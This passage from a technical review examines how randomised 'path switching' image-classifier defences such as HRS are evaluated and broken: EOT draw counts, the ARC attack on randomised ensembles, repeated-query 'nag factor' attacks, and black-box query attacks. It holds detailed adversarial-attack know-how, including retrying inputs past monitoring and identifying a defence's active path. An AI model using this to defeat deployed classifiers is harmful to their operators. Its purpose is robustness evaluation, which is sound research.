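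Oversized steps would therefore make HRS look stronger than it is, but it is unclear whether the attack took them. The paper's PGD formula uses the sign of the gradient, while its appendix describes the attack as gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. If the program multiplied the raw gradient by 0.1 instead of using its sign, the steps could have been tiny. The results also suggest smaller steps than the formula implies, since CW-PGD's 85.5% success rate against five separate networks would be surprising if the last gradient of one network had determined the whole perturbation.

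The number of draws matters most when the paths disagree. If ρ is the mean resultant length of the paths' gradients, and the gradients have equal lengths, the angle θ between an average of $S$ draws and the exact average is roughly given by

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{S}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1\right)}}$$

The table applies this to 30 lower channels, ignoring the small differences that the upper channels add.

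| Draws per step | Average cosine of 0.2 between channels | Channels at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62° | 79° |
| 10 | 30° | 60° |
| 100 | 10° | 28° |
| Exact average | 0° | 0° |

Ten draws from the 30 × 30 version use at most ten of its 900 paths and, on average, between eight and nine of its 30 lower channels. Over 100 steps, the attack would make 1,000 draws and reach about 600 different paths, so much of the error would cancel out unless the steps were too large.

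Sampling is also unnecessary here, since computing the exact average over all 900 paths takes only about three times as much work as EOT with ten draws.

All the attacks were also targeted, which may favour a switching network more than an ordinary one because its paths can fail in different ways. Suppose 300 paths classify an altered picture of a cat as a dog, 300 as a frog and 300 still as a cat. An untargeted attack then succeeds two times in three, but one aimed at "dog" only one time in three. CW-PGD's targeted success rate of 54.5% therefore means that robust accuracy is at most 45.5% on the attacked images, and it could be much lower.

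The effect of testing only small networks is harder to predict. Larger and more accurate networks might learn more similar features, which would help adversarial examples transfer between paths. They might also learn more varied ways to classify the same images, which would hinder transfer. The results do not show which effect would be stronger.

The measured rates also contain some noise. At a budget of 2/255, CW-PGD succeeded more often against three blocks (13.1%) than against two (10.0%), although the three-block network resisted the attack better at every other budget. In the released code, Wang sets the default number of test examples to ten. With ten independent attacks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so anyone repeating the test should use many more examples.

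### When a defence passes the usual checks

Athalye and colleagues listed five common signs that a defence works by spoiling gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no size limit sometimes fail, random search finds adversarial examples, and a larger budget does not help the attacker. HRS does not show the last sign, because attacks on it succeeded more often as the budget grew.

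A defence can show none of the five signs and still lack real robustness, although other researchers had begun to treat their absence as proof of it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how strong the noise should be. PNI showed none of the five signs, but its apparent gains disappeared under EOT.

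Parametric noise injection (PNI) adds noise to a network's weights, with one learned strength per layer. It was tested on a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training with a budget of 4/255. PNI raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attacker averaged over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below the 50.94% of the network without noise.

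Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks, but warn that even EOT may not expose every case. Wang and colleagues used EOT on HRS, so their evidence is better than the checks alone would provide. But an EOT result depends on how many draws it averages over.

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places four small learned filters in front of an existing classifier and picks one at random on each pass. Guesmi and Shafique train the filters to keep clean images recognisable while making the gradients through different filters point in different directions. Their main tests used five EOT draws per attack step. In a separate test on ImageNet, they increased the number of draws for ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier.

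| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At a budget of 8/255, increasing the number of draws from five to 20 halved robust accuracy. At 1/255, accuracy nearly levelled off after ten draws, but at the larger budgets it was still falling. Choosing the number of draws from a pilot test at a small budget could therefore leave too few for a larger budget.

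DRIFT has only four filters, so an attacker could compute the exact average with four gradients, one fewer than the five used in the main tests. Five random draws miss at least one filter about 77% of the time. If 20 draws were not clearly enough for four alternatives, ten may not be enough for 900 paths. This comparison is only suggestive, however, because the number of draws needed depends more on how much the gradients disagree than on how many alternatives there are.

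Guesmi and Shafique also checked that DRIFT's gradients correctly predicted small changes in the loss and that its loss surface was smooth. DRIFT passed both checks, which helps to show that its gradients are usable, but an attacker can still average too few of them.

Adding a technique to an attack can make it weaker. In the main results, the same ViT-B/16 has 56.74% accuracy under PGD with EOT, but 64.17% when the attacker also replaces the filters' gradients with a simple approximation. This approximation is useful for components that have no usable gradient. Because these filters have one, replacing it only discards information.

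### Why an exact average can still fail

Removing all the sampling noise still leaves a problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, analysed PGD on the exact average loss of a randomised ensemble, a finite set of classifiers from which the defender draws one for each prediction. They began with linear classifiers for two classes, each with a score $w_i^{\top}x+b_i$ and a probability $\alpha_i$. If $y$ is the correct label, −1 or 1, the gradient of the average loss is

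$$-y\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$$

where each $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how confident that classifier is. This is also the direction of the gradient for a single classifier with weights $\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$. At each step, the attacker is therefore attacking an auxiliary classifier that may not belong to the ensemble. A perturbation that fools it need not fool any classifier the defender uses.

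This is why the averaged attack fooled neither path in the earlier two-path example with a Euclidean budget.

The gradients can also cancel out. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the two paths score it as $0.3+x$ and $0.3-x$, where a positive score is correct. The paths are equally confident and their gradients are opposite, so the average gradient is zero and PGD does not move. But a change of 0.4 in either direction fools one path. The true robust accuracy is 50%, while PGD measures 100%. Starting from a random point would avoid this particular cancellation.

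Average loss is also a poor substitute for the number of paths fooled. With the usual loss for two classes, a path is wrong when its loss exceeds about 0.69. Suppose one perturbation gives two paths losses of 5.0 and 0.3, and another gives both a loss of 0.9. An attacker who maximises average loss chooses the first, which fools only one path, over the second, which fools both. The CW loss with κ at zero avoids this mistake because it stops changing once a path returns the target label, but averaged CW gradients can still point in an unhelpful direction.

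### The boosted defence and the ARC attack

This weakness had led researchers to overestimate a published defence. Pinot and colleagues proposed boosted adversarial training, which prepares two networks for random selection. The defender trains one network adversarially, then trains a second on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, the pair had 0.55 accuracy under PGD on the average loss, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Under an ℓ2 CW attack, the pair had 0.53 accuracy, an improvement of 0.18.

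Dbouk and Shanbhag tested the defence with an attack called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). ARC deals with the classifiers one at a time, in this order:

1. Start with the classifier that the defender uses most often.
2. Treat it as linear near the current image, and estimate the distance and direction to its nearest decision boundary.
3. Add a push in that direction to the current perturbation, then scale the result to the permitted size.
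4. Test the result on the whole ensemble, and keep it only if expected accuracy has not risen.
5. Go on to the next classifier.

If δ is the current perturbation, $g$ the direction to the boundary and β the strength of the push, the candidate in step 3 for linear classifiers is

$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta+\beta g}{\|\delta+\beta g\|}$$

When the decision boundary is within the perturbation budget, β is large enough that the candidate fools the current classifier regardless of the earlier perturbation. For deep networks, ARC repeats the cycle many times with smaller steps.

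If several two-class linear classifiers all classify an image correctly and some allowed perturbation would fool at least one of them, ARC is guaranteed to find such a perturbation. Averaged PGD lacks this guarantee. In the two-path example with a Euclidean budget, ARC fools one path and gives the correct robust accuracy of 50%.

The guarantee does not cover finding the best perturbation. When each coordinate may change by up to 0.4, following the averaged gradient fools both paths, but one cycle of the linear version of ARC produces a candidate of about (−0.13, −0.4), which fools only path 2. A tester should therefore use both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image.

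The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | One adversarially trained network | Boosted pair, averaged PGD | Boosted pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

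The pair seemed 9 to 15 percentage points more robust than a single network under averaged PGD, but was 3 to 6 points less robust under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained these networks themselves, so the figures do not directly correct the original 0.55, but the reversal appeared in all five designs. On ImageNet, with ResNet-18 and a budget of 4/255, the pair's accuracy was 35.92% under averaged PGD and 19.54% under ARC, compared with 24.33% for the single network.

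The pair seems to have done worse because the defender used the adversarially trained network only about 90% of the time, and an attacker can fool the other network on essentially every image. The pair therefore keeps little more than 90% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. For ResNet-20, that is 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%, close to the 40.71% measured under ARC. Under ARC, the defender did best by never using the other network.

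An equal split is best whenever mixing two networks helps, so a search that seemed to favour a 90% probability for one network was already a sign that the attack was flawed. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that a second group had broken the boosted defence independently.

Adding a random start and ten restarts to the averaged attack did not make it more effective. ResNet-20 kept 62.95% accuracy, slightly more than the 61.10% without them. The restarts find perturbations with a higher average loss, but these may fool the ensemble less often.

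Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked three networks trained with DVERGE, the method that Ensemble-in-One adapts. This case is closer to HRS because adversarial examples made on one network transferred poorly to the others. Each network was about 87% accurate on examples made against another, but failed completely on those made against itself. When the networks were chosen with equal probability and the perturbation budget was 8/255, accuracy was 43.36% under averaged PGD and 14.88% under ARC. Despite this poor transfer, ARC's perturbations made an average of about 2.6 of the three networks misclassify each image.

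Poor transfer from one path to another is therefore weak evidence that no perturbation fools most of them. The 28-point difference cannot be subtracted from the HRS results, because those come from other networks and include attacks with the CW loss. But averaged PGD fell that far short with only three networks and no sampling noise, so EOT's small gain on HRS does not rule out a much stronger attack.

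ARC would need to be adapted for HRS, since visiting all 900 paths in every cycle would be slow. An attacker could visit the 30 lower channels, combining the gradients from all the upper channels at each one, and then check each candidate on all 900 paths. The checks would take little compute because the upper channels are so small. This would bring back some averaging, but only among paths that share most of their weights. HRS also draws its channels with equal probability, so there is no most-used path to attack first. Dbouk and Shanbhag later used a slightly modified version of ARC that works better with equal probabilities.

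Random choice still has some benefits under this attack, since Dbouk and Shanbhag used the attack to measure BARRE's gains. Unlike the paths in HRS, every network in BARRE's ensembles was adversarially trained.

### A better test for HRS

In September 2019, Wang invited other researchers to test HRS with further attacks and offered to supply trained models. A standard set of attacks would be a poor way to do this. Dbouk and Shanbhag point to thirteen published defences that fell in 2020 to attacks customised for each one, although most of their designers had already tried adaptive attacks. A test suited to HRS could go in this order:

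1. Fix one path, attack it, and judge the result on the same path, as Carlini and colleagues advise. HRS paths have no adversarial training, so an untargeted attack at 8/255 should succeed on nearly every image. If it does not, the attack needs repair before it can reveal anything about switching. The step size should be well below the budget, and the tester should add steps until the success rate stops rising.

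2. Turn switching back on and use an independent draw for every gradient. To score a finished image, run it through all 900 paths and record the share that still answer correctly. This gives the expected accuracy exactly, so a lucky final draw cannot affect the result.

3. Double the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, and repeat this at every budget. Then compare the result with an attack on the exact average over all paths. If the exact attack is stronger, there were too few draws.

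4. Use untargeted attacks throughout, and add attacks that do not depend on averaged gradients. ARC is one. Another option is a gradient-free search, such as the Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image. With white-box access, the search can keep the changes that increase the number of fooled paths, which is the attacker's real aim. For each image, the tester should keep the perturbation that fools the most paths, whichever attack found it.

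5. Publish the results path by path. For each image, the report should give the share of paths fooled and show whether the remaining correct answers come from a few lower channels or from many. If an image fools only some of the paths, an attacker who can submit it again will soon succeed.

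## Attackers who can try again

A switching network draws a new path each time an image is submitted, so an attacker whose image fails can simply submit it again. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

PGD succeeded against HRS in 51.1% of cases at a budget of 8/255. With $p = 0.511$, an attacker would succeed at least once in three tries about 88% of the time, and at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time.

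### Why 88% is an upper bound

The calculation assumes that every image has a 51.1% chance of success, but 51.1% is an average over many images. If the attack fools every path on some images and no path on the others, trying again gains nothing. When $p_i$ is the chance of success on image $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ images, the success rate after $k$ tries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

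The two sides are equal only if all images have the same $p_i$. The table shows three ways to get the same first-try result.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.1% on every image | 51.1% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| 100% on 30% of images, 52.75% on 40%, zero on 30% | 51.1% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 100% on 51.1% of images, zero on the rest | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

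Wang and colleagues do not report how success varied between images. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, attacked a different defence, a digit classifier that smooths each image before classifying it. Without randomness, each adversarial example either always worked or never did. When they added random noise to every pixel before smoothing, many examples worked on some runs and failed on others. If HRS behaves similarly, an attacker's success rate against it after three tries lies between 51.1% and 88%.

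An attacker with a single try does best with the image that fools the most paths, but with unlimited tries, an image that fools just one path is enough. In the 30 × 30 version of HRS, an image that fools every path through one lower channel succeeds once in 30 tries on average, and has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. An image that fools a single path needs 900 tries on average. Since HRS does not use adversarial training, a white-box attacker can probably fool almost any single path at 8/255, so switching would only delay an attacker with unlimited tries at that budget.

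### The nag factor

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same input many times, sees only the label and needs only one misclassification. They call a random defence's weakness to this attack the nag factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

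If a randomised classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it labels all $N$ submissions of that image correctly with probability $p^N$. A deterministic version that makes one random draw and keeps it is also correct with probability $p$ over that draw, but repeating the query cannot change its answer. Since $p^N \le p$, the deterministic version does at least as well on average. Lucas and colleagues state this result for each image, which is too strong because an unlucky fixed draw can misclassify an image that most draws get right.

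One test of the argument used randomised smoothing. A classifier labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. These labels were shuffled into groups of $n$, and the most common label in each group became one prediction. With $n = 100$, the value in the original smoothing design, this gave 1,000 predictions per image. The deterministic version used the same noise for every prediction. Its accuracy stayed constant as the number of tries grew, while the randomised version's accuracy fell below it, even with $n = 100$. The test images had no adversarial changes, so repetition alone caused the extra errors.

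HRS probably has the same problem. Suppose the deviation Wang and colleagues report for the 30 × 30 version is the standard deviation over repeated tests, with a path drawn separately for each image. The network would then classify about 78.7% of clean images correctly on one pass, but only about 73.3% correctly on two passes in a row.

### The case for deterministic defences

Lucas and colleagues also ran white-box PGD attacks on randomised and deterministic versions of three defences. The two versions of randomised smoothing were equally robust once each prediction used about five noisy copies. An energy-based defence, which adds noise and then adjusts the image to look more typical of the training data, was almost equally robust in both versions. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, had 67% robust accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with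 fresh noise. Three patterns were enough to match fresh noise.

They conclude that these defences get their robustness mainly from averaging or from cleaning the image, and that designers should avoid randomness where possible. The 21-point difference for DiffPure is still large, although some of it may come from an attack that works poorly when the noise changes.

The conclusion does not apply to an HRS network fixed on one path, because an attacker who knows the path can probably fool the network on nearly every image. The $p^N$ argument holds only if the attacker has not adapted the image to that path. A vote over all the paths would be a better deterministic counterpart to HRS.

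Deterministic defences are also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues propose searching a grid of points in a small one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around an image, and comparing the results with PGD in the same slice. They tested this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence already known to obscure gradients. Grid search found adversarial examples for 95% of the images that any of their methods could attack successfully, while one run of PGD found them for only 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The much larger gap on the defended network showed that PGD was missing adversarial examples.

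### When tries are limited

The nag factor matters most when queries are cheap and carry little risk. Suppose instead that a monitoring system catches each failed try with probability $c$, and that being caught ends the attack. The attacker's overall chance of success is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,c}$$

If monitoring catches 10% of failures, an attacker who keeps retrying an image with a 51.1% chance per try still succeeds before being caught 91% of the time, compared with 26% for an image that fools only one lower channel in 30. Monitoring therefore helps most when switching already keeps the chance per try low.

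Randomness also makes it harder for an attacker to find an input in advance that is certain to succeed. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) gives the example of a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of adversarial inputs. An attacker with a copy of the detector can generate a few thousand inputs, keep the few that pass, and submit only those. The paper proposes drawing a detector at random from a large family for each input. An attacker on HRS can still compute how many of the 900 paths each image fools and submit the image that fools the most, but success is certain only if that image fools all of them.

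Sharad and colleagues found that white-box attacks defeated all three randomised defences they tested, although more randomness forced the attacker to run more iterations or make larger changes. They suggest that randomised defences may suit applications where the attacker has to work in real time or keep the changes small.

### Attackers who see only the outputs

A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients and has to learn from the network's answers. The Square Attack, for example, changes part of an image, requests new scores, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over its closest rival shrinks. Suppose a switching network answers the query for the original image with path $a$ and the query for the changed image with path $b$. If $m$ is the correct class's lead, the attacker measures

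$$m_b(x+\delta)-m_a(x) = \big[m_b(x+\delta)-m_b(x)\big] + \big[m_b(x)-m_a(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the change, and the second is the difference between the two paths. Suppose a change lowers the lead by 0.01 on every path, while the leads on different paths have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation is roughly normal, an attacker who compares one answer for each image will correctly identify the change as useful only 56% of the time. Averaging 50 answers for each image raises this to 84%, but takes 100 queries instead of two.

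In *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a defence close to path switching. They randomly changed how vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, processed those patches on each pass. When they shuffled the position information of some patches, the Square Attack failed on 92.6% of images, compared with 1.2% for the undefended network, and clean accuracy stayed at 81.4%. However, the attack ran for at most 100 iterations. Gu and colleagues argue that averaging over repeated queries would take too many queries, but they do not test this.

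An attacker may not need averaging when a defence has only a few possible answers. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a randomised defence that returns one of two loss values for each input. An attacker can repeat a query until both values appear and then use the larger one, which reliably guides the attack. This takes only about five times as many queries. A five-channel Block Switching network can return only five sets of scores for one image, and an attacker would see all five after about 11 queries on average. The attacker could then compare answers from the same channel by matching similar sets of scores before and after a small change to the image. This matching is easier when the channels' scores differ more.

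Random paths can give extra information to an attacker who sees only labels. A fixed network returns the same label until the image crosses a decision boundary. With a switching network, the attacker can submit the same image 100 times and use the share of wrong labels to estimate the share of paths fooled, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The attacker can then use this estimate to guide further changes to the image.

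### Random logit scaling and gradient confusion

Two defences from 2026 give current figures for black-box attacks. They alter a network's output scores and leave its paths unchanged, so their results do not show how well HRS would perform.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by one random positive number on each query. This changes the confidence values but keeps the classes in the same order, so clean accuracy does not change. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, the Square Attack succeeded every time without the defence. Its success rate fell to 59.85% with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, and to 43.05% with multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000.

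In separate tests, the attacker averaged several answers to each query. The table compares random logit scaling with a defence that adds a little noise to the input.

| Answers averaged | Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% | 56.76% |
| 5 | 50.50% | 41.22% | 77.36% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% | 82.70% |
| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% | 96.97% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% | 92.79% |
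| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% | 83.69% |

With the wider range of multipliers, averaging ten answers made little difference, but averaging 25 raised the attack's success rate to about 76%. A test that stopped at ten would have greatly overstated the defence's strength. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries can remove the randomness, but argue that needing so many makes attacks harder to carry out and easier to detect. They also note that their defence does little against attackers who use only the label, because it never changes the label.

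*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed bias instead of random noise. The defence keeps the predicted label but adjusts the probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one. The same image always gets the same answer, so averaging repeated answers cannot remove the bias. With a limit of 1,000 queries and the same perturbation budget, the Square Attack succeeded on 30.71% of CIFAR-10 images against this defence, compared with 47.31% against random logit scaling and 99.38% without a defence.

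A predictable bias can still be exploited. On ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues tried an attack that reverses its search direction whenever it stops making progress. It succeeded 30.12% of the time against gradient confusion, compared with 24.04% for averaging ten answers. Against random logit scaling, averaging was stronger, succeeding 36.19% of the time compared with 23.55%. The reversing attack was designed for another defence, so one designed for gradient confusion might do better.

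### When to draw a new path

The operator of a switching network can pick a new path at random for every query, use a secret key to pick the path for each image, or keep one path for a set period.

| Choice | What a repeated query reveals | Can an honest user get different answers to the same image? |
|---|---|---|
| New path for every query | The answer of another random path | Yes, at any time |
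| Path fixed for each image by a secret key | Nothing new | No, as long as the key and the image file stay the same |
| Path fixed for a period | Nothing new until the path changes | Yes, but only in different periods |

Choosing a new path for every query makes answers inconsistent. The same estimate that gave 73.3% accuracy over two passes implies that the 30 × 30 version of HRS would get about 11% of clean images right on one pass and wrong on the other. *Dashed Line Defense* avoids this by using a deterministic version by default. However, when paths are random, an attacker who needs to succeed every time cannot rely on one favourable path.

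A system with a secret key selects the path using a keyed hash of the image, a number that looks random to anyone without the key. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying a model through its answers, fixes its random choices for each input in a similar way. Repeating a query then reveals nothing new, but any input that gets a wrong answer will get it every time. An adversarial example that works once on a keyed switching network will keep working until the operator changes the key.

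The key does not prevent an attacker from submitting slightly different copies of an image. Changing one pixel by one step gives a new hash and usually a new path, and Sharad and colleagues note that small changes to a successful adversarial example very likely leave it successful. Submitting such copies is therefore much like retrying the same image with a new random path each time. The operator could hash a coarser version of the image so that similar copies share a path, but an attacker could then compare the scores of nearby images without the path changing between them.

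If the defence keeps the same path for a period, an attacker faces an unchanging network during that time. A white-box attacker who sees scores can compare one answer with the outputs of all 900 paths, identify the active path and attack it directly. A black-box attacker can compare queries as if the network were not randomised. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, the Square Attack needed only about 115 queries on average to fool an undefended ResNet-18, so even a short period could be long enough on a busy service.
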